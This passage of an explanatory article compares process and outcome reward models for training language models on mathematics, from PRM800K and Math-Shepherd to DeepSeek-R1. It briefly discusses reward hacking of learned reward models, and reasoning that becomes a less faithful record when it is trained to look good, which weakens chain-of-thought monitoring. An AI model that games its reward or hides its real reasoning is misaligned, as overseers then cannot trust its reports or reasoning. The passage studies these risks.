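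Choosing the examples to label in this way is called active learning. OpenAI compared how fast performance rose with and without it, and estimated that it made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The gain seemed to shrink at 200 solutions per problem, perhaps because that was already a fifth of the pool.

The researchers retrained the selecting model between rounds when they made PRM800K, so the 2.6 figure doesn't quite apply to it. Retraining in the small experiment was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help but said they had no concrete evidence for it.

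This kind of selection also needs an answer key to tell which solutions are wrong. Duan and colleagues later avoided this need by using a PRM with many output heads, small separate predictors on top of a shared network. They collect a label only if the heads' average prediction is uncertain about a step or the heads disagree.

The paper's labels came from a language model instead of people. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a PRM trained with half the labels matched one trained on the full set of 100,000 solutions. After training on data selected from more than a million further solutions, the PRM scored 75.0. The paper reports a score of 57.5 for the earlier PRM trained on human labels, though the two training sets differ in more than the source of their labels.

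### Why the 2022 result was nearly a tie

Lightman and colleagues think their result differs from that of Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind because of the amount of supervision. The DeepMind team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In the small-model experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, as DeepMind had found, but process supervision did better once there was much more of it.

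Even in small numbers, step labels beat outcome labels for the same number of solutions. But checking an answer costs almost nothing, so a developer can usually get far more outcome labels. A few thousand step labels may then add very little.

The difficulty of the problems may matter too. On a hard problem, most of the generator's solutions contain an error, so marking another one wrong gives a reward model very little information, while marking where the error occurs is still informative. Lightman and colleagues believe process supervision did so well because locating errors makes credit assignment easier. Process supervision would have had less of an advantage on DeepMind's grade-school problems. OpenAI changed the model, the dataset and the number of labels all at once, so the two papers cannot show how much each change contributed.

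A later theoretical paper, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, under standard assumptions about data coverage. Coverage means, roughly, that the training attempts include enough of what a good policy would do. This assumption may not hold on hard problems, where a model rarely produces a good solution.

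### A negative alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. It had also produced better results, so they said it had a "negative alignment tax", which could encourage developers to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the qualification "at least in the math domain".

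The experiment supports only part of this. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they never rewarded a policy for its steps. They showed only that a PRM is better at picking from a fixed set of solutions. The announcement is misleading on this point because it opens by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, an early attempt to use PRM rewards in reinforcement learning, found that they raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on MATH.

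OpenAI did not measure safety either. It counted a chosen solution as a success if the final answer was right, whatever the reasoning, and reported nothing like DeepMind's trace error. A PRM would get no credit for rejecting rollout D, and would lose a point if it then chose a solution with a wrong answer. The PRM's chosen solutions may well have had much sounder reasoning than the ORM's, but the published scores don't measure this.

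Jan Leike, who co-authored the paper, separates three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: a performance tax (the model gets worse at its tasks), a development tax (the money and effort spent on aligning it) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). The 2023 result concerns only the performance tax. There was clearly a development tax too, because people had to label the steps while software could check the answers. If the greatest-common-factor solution took a typical amount of time to label, labelling 75,000 solutions took about 5,800 hours.

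Later evidence also suggests that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning a less faithful record of how it reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about process supervision but allow that it might also make models reason more safely. Bowen Baker worked on both this paper and the 2023 one, and his 2023 co-authors John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the later paper.

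The industry's advice is similarly cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers prefer not to train a model's reasoning to "look nice", but names process supervision as a possible exception if research shows that its safety benefits are worth the loss.

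## Step scores computed from final answers instead of human labels

Labelling PRM800K probably took people thousands of hours, while a program can check a final answer with almost no human effort. Since late 2023, several groups have tried to compute process rewards, which score individual steps, from answer checks alone. These scores take little human effort to produce and can raise accuracy, but they measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

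### Scoring a step by what follows it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, developed the continuation-based scoring mentioned earlier, which most later work builds on. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a probability by repeated random sampling. A second model, the completer, finishes the partial solution N times, and the endings give two possible labels for step t:

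$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{correct endings}}{N}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one ending is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Rollout B of the pen problem multiplies correctly and then subtracts wrongly. If N is 8, six of the eight continuations from the multiplication step might end at £8. Two of the eight from the bad subtraction might still end there, because the completer sometimes checks the subtraction by adding 12 + 9, gets 21 instead of 20, and corrects the answer.

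| Step | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | Correct |
| 20 − 12 = 9 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | Incorrect |

The soft label at least reflects the drop, while the hard label marks both steps as good because one lucky recovery is enough. If the completer had corrected the mistake in seven of the eight attempts, the wrong subtraction would have had a soft label of 0.875. The opposite error happens on hard problems, where a correct step scores 0 because the completer can't solve the rest of the problem.

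Sampling more continuations makes the hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If the completer recovers from a wrong step a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 68 percent with four samples and 90 percent with eight. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with theirs on 86 percent of steps at four samples per step, and agreement fell as the number of samples grew. Soft labels came closer to the human ones with more samples, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

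The labels were also much worse when the completer had not trained on the questions it was labelling. The method may therefore work poorly on problems that nobody has solved, which also lack the answer key it needs.

For the main dataset, Wang and colleagues collected about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and sampled eight continuations from every step, so a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces the sampling by using a binary search to find the first error. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If none reaches the correct answer, the search continues in the first half; otherwise, it continues in the second. A 16-step solution then takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16.

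The resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model had written for each MATH-500 problem. Its choice was correct on 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 40.4 percent for an ORM and 39.4 percent for majority voting. On GSM8K, it beat the ORM by only 1.4 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward model to train policies with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

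| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with the ORM | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with the Monte Carlo PRM | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of scoring steps rather than whole solutions, even though both reward models get their labels from answer checks. The PRM's labels drew on eight extra continuations per step, so it learned from far more answer checks than the ORM did. The experiment also didn't include PPO with the answer check itself as the reward, which is the baseline most developers would now use.

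The PRM had been better than majority voting at choosing the policy's MATH answers, but it was worse after being used to train the policy (41.1 against 42.3 percent). Wang and colleagues think the policy had become too strong for the PRM.

*Math-Shepherd* also reports that its process reward model outperformed one trained on PRM800K's human labels. This is weak evidence about which kind of label is better, because PRM800K covers GPT-4's solutions, which differ from the ones being ranked, and the automatically labeled dataset was four times larger.

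### Monte Carlo labels against judges and people

In January 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published a more informative comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team first used *Math-Shepherd*'s method on a larger scale, with about 500,000 problems, six to eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per step. None of the resulting PRMs beat a majority vote among eight answers, so the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources.

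Each PRM received two scores. The best-of-8 score is the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight solutions. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting solutions with no errors, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores zero on ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
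|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2 on best-of-8, more than any of them. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7.

Only the two middle rows compare labelling methods on the same solutions. There, labels from the judge (a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model) led to a score 6.4 points higher than Monte Carlo labels at finding errors and 0.6 points lower at picking answers. The human labels covered different solutions, so differences in that row could come from the source of the labels or from the data. Still, the PRM trained on human labels had the fewest examples, all from MATH, and its lead was largest on problems harder than MATH. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level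 problems, it scored 44.3, against 19.8 for Monte Carlo on the Qwen data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it scored lower, at 68.2 against 74.0.

The PRM that is worst at finding errors is the best at picking answers, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the best-of-8 test. Their policy model often reached right answers through wrong steps, and did so more often on harder problems. Because the test counts only the final answer, as OpenAI's 2023 experiment did, a PRM that misses the bad step can outscore one that catches it.

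ProcessBench contains 259 solutions from Omni-MATH of the same kind as rollout D. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data caught 1.2 percent of them, and the one trained on human labels caught 28.2 percent.

Another sign of trouble was that in several published PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, the last step got the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were behaving much like ORMs.

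The right way to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. Multiplying suits human step labels, but a Monte Carlo score already estimates the chance of reaching the correct final answer. A sound solution to a hard problem might score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 as the remaining work gets easier. Multiplying these scores gives 0.24, which penalises the solution because the problem was hard at the start. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best for Monte Carlo PRMs, while products and minimums suited the PRMs trained on judgments.

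Their remedy was a consensus filter that kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge put the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

They then filtered a larger set from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Hard labels had been no better than soft ones on the raw data, but were clearly better after filtering. The most lenient cutoff, which counted a step as correct if even one of eight continuations succeeded, also worked best. This is odd, since the completer can easily recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Presumably the stricter cutoffs marked too many correct steps on hard problems as wrong, while the judge could remove the lenient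 cutoff's false positives during filtering.

The final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on best-of-8, finally beating the majority vote. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 and 69.3. Qwen's ORM of the same size scored almost as well on best-of-8, at 68.9, but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. So the better step scores made little difference in picking the right answer. The improvement also came from adding a judge, so the labels are no longer computed purely from final answers.

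### Process rewards from an outcome model

Monte Carlo labelling needs a separate and costly sampling stage. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids it by building an ORM in a form that can be split into tokens. The ORM is itself a language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of a frozen reference model, π_ref. Its score for a solution y is a log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the text:

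$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

β is a constant that sets the scale. The two sides are equal because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Training needs only checks of the final answer, and it raises the total for solutions that end correctly and lowers it for the rest. Each term in the sum then serves as the reward for one token, although no one has labelled any tokens or steps.

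Suppose that, on rollout B, the trained model gives the multiplication a probability of 0.6 where the reference gives 0.5, and gives the bad subtraction 0.05 where the reference gives 0.10. With β at 1, the steps score log 1.2 = +0.18 and log 0.5 = −0.69. The total is −0.51, which the sigmoid function converts to a 37.5 percent predicted chance of a right answer. The training signal applied only to the total, so the split between the steps comes from what the model has learned across many solutions and need not match a person's view of where the mistake is.

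PRIME, the method introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), uses an implicit PRM in reinforcement learning. The policy writes a group of rollouts, and a program checks their answers. The implicit PRM trains on these results first, and then the policy trains on both the PRM's token rewards and the answer checks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the method compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Because the PRM updates on every batch, it has a better chance of keeping up with the policy than the fixed PRM in *Math-Shepherd*.

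Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, PRIME improved on the supervised fine-tuned version by an average of 15.1 percent across several reasoning benchmarks. The final model beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. The 15.1 percent gain comes from the whole reinforcement-learning run, including the answer check, though it is sometimes quoted as the value of the process rewards. If the answer check helped at all, the gain over outcome rewards alone must be smaller.

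Implicit PRMs have done badly at detecting wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues tested two that the PRIME researchers had released. Both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, and even on GSM8K they marked fewer than half of the error-free solutions as correct. On best-of-8 they scored 61.6 and 62.0, over four points below majority voting. These were fixed models tested on another policy's solutions, which is not how PRIME uses them, so the rewards may still work in training. But the results show that a model can produce token rewards even if it is poor at identifying correct steps.

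*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also reports that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to an outcome-trained implicit PRM brought no improvement. That would make sense if the step labels, which take more computation to produce, mostly repeat what the model had already learned from the answer checks.

### A few human labels and many answer checks

Human step labels locate errors well but are scarce, and outcome labels have the opposite strengths. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, published in September 2026, train one reward model on both. They treat a solution as being in one of two states after each step: valid, or containing an error that nothing has yet fixed. For every step the model predicts a break probability α, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability β (unrelated to the β above), that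 it fixes a spoiled one. The probability of being valid after step t is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

and p starts at 1. Let rollout B carry on with a third step that notices the error and changes £9 to £8. If the break probability is 0.02 for the multiplication, p falls to 0.98. The bad subtraction, with a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, takes it to 0.10. The correction, with 0.02 and 0.8, brings it back to 0.82. A score that multiplies step probabilities could never rise again after the subtraction.

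The step labels supervise p at each step a person marked, and the outcome labels supervise p at the end of the solution. The final value of p depends on every α and β before it, so an outcome label also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps. The standard model used a random 20 percent of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. A language-model judge had already helped to filter out doubtful cases, so the outcome labels were not raw answer checks.

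Gan and colleagues compared versions trained on one kind of label or both. Beam search here builds solutions step by step, keeping the four partial solutions that the reward model scores highest. The last column is the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
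| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

As in Qwen's results, outcome labels are nearly sufficient for picking answers, but human labels help a lot with finding errors. When the researchers stopped the outcome labels from adjusting earlier steps, the ProcessBench score fell by 4.0 points and the beam search score by 6.7. Removing repair lowered them by only 1.3 and 3.3 points.

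The reinforcement-learning result is weaker than it looks. Training with the combined model raised the average score by 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO with an answer check, which reached 63.0. The combined model supplied rewards only on questions where every sampled attempt had failed, because GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from them. The whole gain came from AIME, where accuracy was 38.9 percent against 23.3 for GRPO. On the other five benchmarks, the combined model averaged 70.7 and GRPO 70.9. Perhaps step scores help most on problems so hard that every attempt fails, as the design intends, but one benchmark is weak evidence for this.

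### Can totals teach what steps are worth?

All of these methods assume that final results contain enough information to value the steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie) gives conditions under which that is true. Its learner has a fixed set of attempts by an old policy, each with H steps and a single total reward. It fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to the observed total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

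Their main theorem limits how wrong the invented rewards can be about a new policy π:

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

The left side is the gap between the new policy's average reward, as estimated from the invented rewards, and its true average reward. On the right, |D| is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling |D| halves the bound. The symbol ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor.

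The important quantity is C_sa, which measures how well the old policy's attempts cover what the new policy does. It is one of two such measures:

$$C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s,a;t)}{P_{\text{old}}(s,a;t)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}$$

State-action coverage, C_sa, compares the new and old policies one state and action at a time. Here P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and old policies take action a in state s at step t. Trajectory coverage, C_traj, compares the policies on whole attempts, so P_new and P_old are the probabilities that they produce attempt τ. C_traj can be far larger than C_sa.

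In an example with 20 steps and two options at each, the state records only the step number. The old policy picks at random and the new one always takes the first option. At each step the new policy takes that option twice as often, so C_sa is 2. The full run of 20 first options is 2²⁰ times as likely under the new policy, so C_traj is about a million. An analysis based on whole attempts would put the data requirement roughly half a million times higher than one based on single steps.

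The smaller number is enough even though errors in the invented rewards can cancel. A function might overrate the first half of an attempt and underrate the second half by the same amount, and the total would still match. The proof relies on many attempts passing through the same state. The beginning of one attempt then appears with the endings of others, and errors that cancel in one pairing won't cancel in the rest. The totals can match across all the pairings only if the errors on beginnings and endings are nearly constant.

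### Rewarding progress rather than prospects

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also analyse rewards that come from sampling continuations. The Q-function of a policy μ, written Q(s, a), is the average reward that μ goes on to earn after action a in state s. A soft Monte Carlo label estimates exactly this, with the completer as μ. The advantage function subtracts V(s), what μ would have earned on average from that state anyway:

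$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

This is the same idea as GRPO's advantage, but for one step instead of a whole rollout. In the pen example, suppose five of eight attempts from the bare question succeed, a success rate of 0.625. The multiplication raises the rate to 0.75, an advantage of +0.125. The bad subtraction lowers it to 0.25, an advantage of −0.5. Writing down £9 as the answer lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.25. The three advantages add up to −0.625, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting success rate of 0.625.

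For any attempt, the advantages sum to the final reward minus the starting expectation. That expectation doesn't depend on what the policy then does, so a policy that maximises total advantage also maximises the real reward. The theorem holds for any choice of μ, even a bad one, provided the estimates are accurate where they need to be. Summing Q-values has no such guarantee. In the same example, the two steps would score 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for a solution with a wrong final answer, because the sum counts the same chance of success more than once.

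The paper uses a small example to prove that this can mislead. A policy first chooses room b or room c, which earns no reward. It then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 in room b, or between 2/3 and 1/2 in room c. The best plan is to enter b and take the 1, but the policy μ always takes the worse option in either room.

| Best path through | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
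| Room b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Because μ makes no use of room b, the Q-function gives no credit for entering it, and a policy trained on Q-values goes to room c and loses a third of the available reward. Advantages give the correct order. The paper lists *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that rely on Q-functions. Step-by-step PPO in *Math-Shepherd* still raised accuracy, so the example proves only that such rewards can fail, not that they usually do. Still, anyone building rewards from Monte Carlo scores can convert them to advantages by subtracting the previous step's score, with negligible extra computation.

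### When the state is the whole text so far

Unlike in the 20-step example, a language model's next token can depend on everything already written, so the state is the whole text so far and each action adds to it. By the last step, the state contains the entire attempt, and the probability of reaching it is the probability of writing that exact text. C_sa is therefore at least as large as C_traj, and since it can never be larger, the two are equal. If the state in the 20-step example recorded all the earlier choices, C_sa would rise from 2 to about a million. The paper acknowledges this in a passage on training from preferences between answers.

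The theorem still holds in this case, but it is less useful to a developer. Standard guarantees for learning from real step rewards depend on the same coverage number, so outcome data still have a similar guarantee, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. However, the exponential saving from C_traj to C_sa disappears, as does the argument about recombined beginnings and endings, since a given text has only one beginning. If coverage is extremely poor, neither guarantee is useful.

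The bound is still informative when the new policy stays close to the old one. Suppose the new policy behaves like the old one with its wrong answers removed. If the old policy solves a problem with probability p, every correct solution becomes 1/p times as likely, and both coverage numbers equal 1/p. That is 4 for a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, and 10,000 for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. So the theorem supports outcome rewards mainly on problems the model already solves occasionally.

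In practice, a neural network may treat "4 × 3 = 12" and "the pens cost £12" as nearly the same situation, which would restore some of the overlap between attempts. The theorem covers this case only if one defines states by their meaning and the policy depends only on that meaning.

### The 2026 case for step labels

Two works from 2026 reach conclusions that seem to contradict the 2025 theorem. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether step t was good or bad. Emadi defines states by their content, ignoring wording, and assumes that later steps blur the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. At most a fraction η of the difference survives each step. The number of outcomes needed is then at least

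$$n \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where Δ² measures the difference immediately after step t, and ε is the total error that the test may make. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps still to come. With Δ² at 0.1 and a million outcomes, one can assess steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7.

Emadi notes that the 2025 theorem's equivalence doesn't carry over, because coverage grows exponentially with length in this setting. A simple case suggests that the two papers are describing the same difficulty. Suppose a policy gets each step right 90 percent of the time and never recovers from an error. After a correct step with 50 steps to go, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. After a wrong step it never succeeds, so outcomes provide very little information about the step. For a policy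 that made no later mistakes, the same step would determine whether the solution succeeds. Switching to that policy makes a fully correct ending 194 times as likely, and this factor goes into the coverage number, C_sa. Emadi states the exponential explicitly in the result, while Jia, Rakhlin and Xie include it in C_sa.

Emadi's result also limits Monte Carlo labels. Sampling more continuations from an early step reduces the noise, but if their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, they never provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred continuations provide less information than ten independent ones. With real step labels, the loss of signal starts over at each labeled step. If all steps blur the signal equally, evenly spaced checks work best, so a judge need not rate every step, but the number of checks still has to grow almost in proportion to the length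 of the reasoning.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) studies how to train a verifier, a model that decides whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo concludes that learning from outcome labels takes about n/ln n times as many solutions as learning from step labels, where n is the number of steps. The factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The advantage of step labels disappears unless different models can produce the same answers through different reasoning.

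Guo points out that this is compatible with the 2025 theorem, because the theorem ignores factors that grow as a power of the length, and n/ln n is smaller than n. The assumptions also differ in other ways.

| | *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* | Emadi | Guo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A policy with high final reward | A verdict on one step | A verifier for whole solutions |
| Key assumption | The old attempts cover the new policy well | Later steps blur earlier ones | The same answers can come from different reasoning |
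| Advantage of step labels | At most a power of the length | Exponential in the distance to the end | About n/ln n |

I would put less weight on Guo's formula than on the others.

The error bounds stated in the thesis for the two kinds of label both contain the factor n, so dividing one by the other leaves a ratio of logarithms, not n/ln n. Guo concedes that the bounds are also far too loose to apply to models of practical size. The measured result is better evidence. On MATH solutions averaging 14.3 steps, step labels were 4.8 times as efficient, close to the predicted 5.4.

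Even that advantage depends on counting labelled solutions, as Guo does, so that a solution with 14 step labels counts the same as one with a single outcome label. In the measured result, the step-trained verifier needed about three times as many individual labels. Step labels are the better choice only when solutions are scarce or when labelling every step of a solution costs less than about five times as much as checking its answer. It costs far more than that when people label the steps and an automatic answer key checks the answers.

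## DeepSeek-R1 and the choice of outcome rewards alone

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. It trained their reasoning mainly with automatic checks of the answer. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions to imitate. The long supplement to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* also covers methods the company tried and gave up, including process reward models.

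### A reward for answers and format

R1-Zero's reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy part was 1 if the model's final answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, software ran the code against test cases, and for science questions it checked whether the model had picked the correct option. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Neither part depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training data because they are hard to verify.

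DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or to 86.7 percent with majority voting.

The attempts also got much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. Some of the late improvement came from a higher length limit. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

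R1-Zero shows that a strong model can learn long, self-correcting reasoning from answer checks alone. But there was no matching run with a PRM, so the result doesn't show whether step rewards would have worked better, or equally well with fewer attempts. The AIME scores also don't measure errors in the reasoning traces.

### Three objections to process reward models

DeepSeek did try a PRM early in the project, and gives three reasons for dropping it.

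The first is that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2023 by training its generator to put each step on a new line. R1-Zero's attempts are less orderly because the model abandons one approach and goes back to try another, and the abandoned approach may be a mistake or a useful part of the search. In its discussion of PPO's critic, the supplement makes the related point that later text may revise or contradict earlier text, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial attempt.

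This is a good objection to labels that stop at the first error, but a weaker one to fine-grained rewards in general. PRIME scores tokens, so nobody has to decide where a step begins, and Gan and colleagues' model allows for errors that are corrected later.

DeepSeek's second reason is that each step has to be labelled as correct or incorrect. It argues that human labelling doesn't scale and that automatic labelling may not be good enough. Qwen's results from the same month mostly support this, since Monte Carlo labels alone had failed and adding a language-model judge only slightly improved how well answers were picked.

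People don't have to label every attempt, because the PRM can generalise from a labelled sample. PRM800K's 75,000 solutions would be about 1.4 percent of R1-Zero's attempts. But the sample becomes less representative as the policy changes, and R1-Zero wrote very differently at step 10,000 than at step 1,000. Yang and colleagues add that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors in problems near the limit of expert ability.

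Third, DeepSeek says that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the whole pipeline. DeepSeek cites earlier research on reward models to support "inevitably" but doesn't show a PRM being hacked. The objection also applies to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek avoided for reasoning too. Retraining does add work, but PRIME updates its PRM on every batch using answer checks that the training run needs anyway. Other groups have since successfully trained policies against PRMs.

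DeepSeek's overall verdict on PRMs is milder than the third objection suggests. It found them good at reranking a model's answers and at guiding a search, but says that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were limited compared with the extra computation. It gives no figures to support this, such as accuracy with and without the PRM, and does not state the PRM's size or describe its labels. It also warns that its failures do not mean such methods can't produce good reasoning models.

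Another reason for caution is that in the initial phase of the project DeepSeek used models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, on which reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME with any reward DeepSeek mentions. Testing the PRM on those models would have been unfair, but the supplement doesn't specify which models DeepSeek used for that test.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, without success. In this method, a value model estimates how promising each partial solution is, and the search extends the best ones. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each point, and the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train the value model well enough for the policy and the search to keep improving each other. This supports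 DeepSeek's second objection, since it was again hard to get reliable scores for unfinished reasoning.

### Where human judgment remained in R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one attempt. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated between imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

R1's training began with a few thousand "cold-start" examples. R1-Zero wrote solutions, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style, using "I" instead of R1-Zero's "we". A language model then rewrote more with these as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says its motive was mainly to improve the product, because users find such reasoning more engaging. It also acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they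 should.

The first stage of reinforcement learning then added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories, because a program computes it from the reasoning rather than the answer. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent but made coding performance slightly worse.

Next, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again, on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. Rules couldn't check the answers in some of the reasoning samples, so DeepSeek-V3 compared those answers with references. Its instructions defined an answer as correct if both the reasoning and the conclusion agreed with the reference. DeepSeek therefore selected some of R1's training data partly by judging the reasoning, though it accepted or rejected each solution as a whole.

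A second stage of reinforcement learning produced the final model. The table shows R1's results at these stages. CNMO is a Chinese high-school olympiad, Codeforces is a competitive-programming site, and ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Codeforces rating | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1444 | 53.6 |
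| Dev1 | Cold-start imitation | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1534 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1687 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1746 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2029 | 92.3 |

Dev1, which scores 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, is the base model after imitating a few thousand examples, not R1-Zero with further training. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that imposing a human style lowers scores. DeepSeek had argued that human patterns of reasoning may hold a model back, and R1 never recovered R1-Zero's score on CNMO, but DeepSeek attributes Dev1's gap on AIME to the small number of examples. If so, it is surprising how much so few examples improved on the base model, which scored 15.6 percent at the start of R1-Zero's run, once outcome rewards had produced the reasoning to copy.

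### Preference rewards for the last 400 steps

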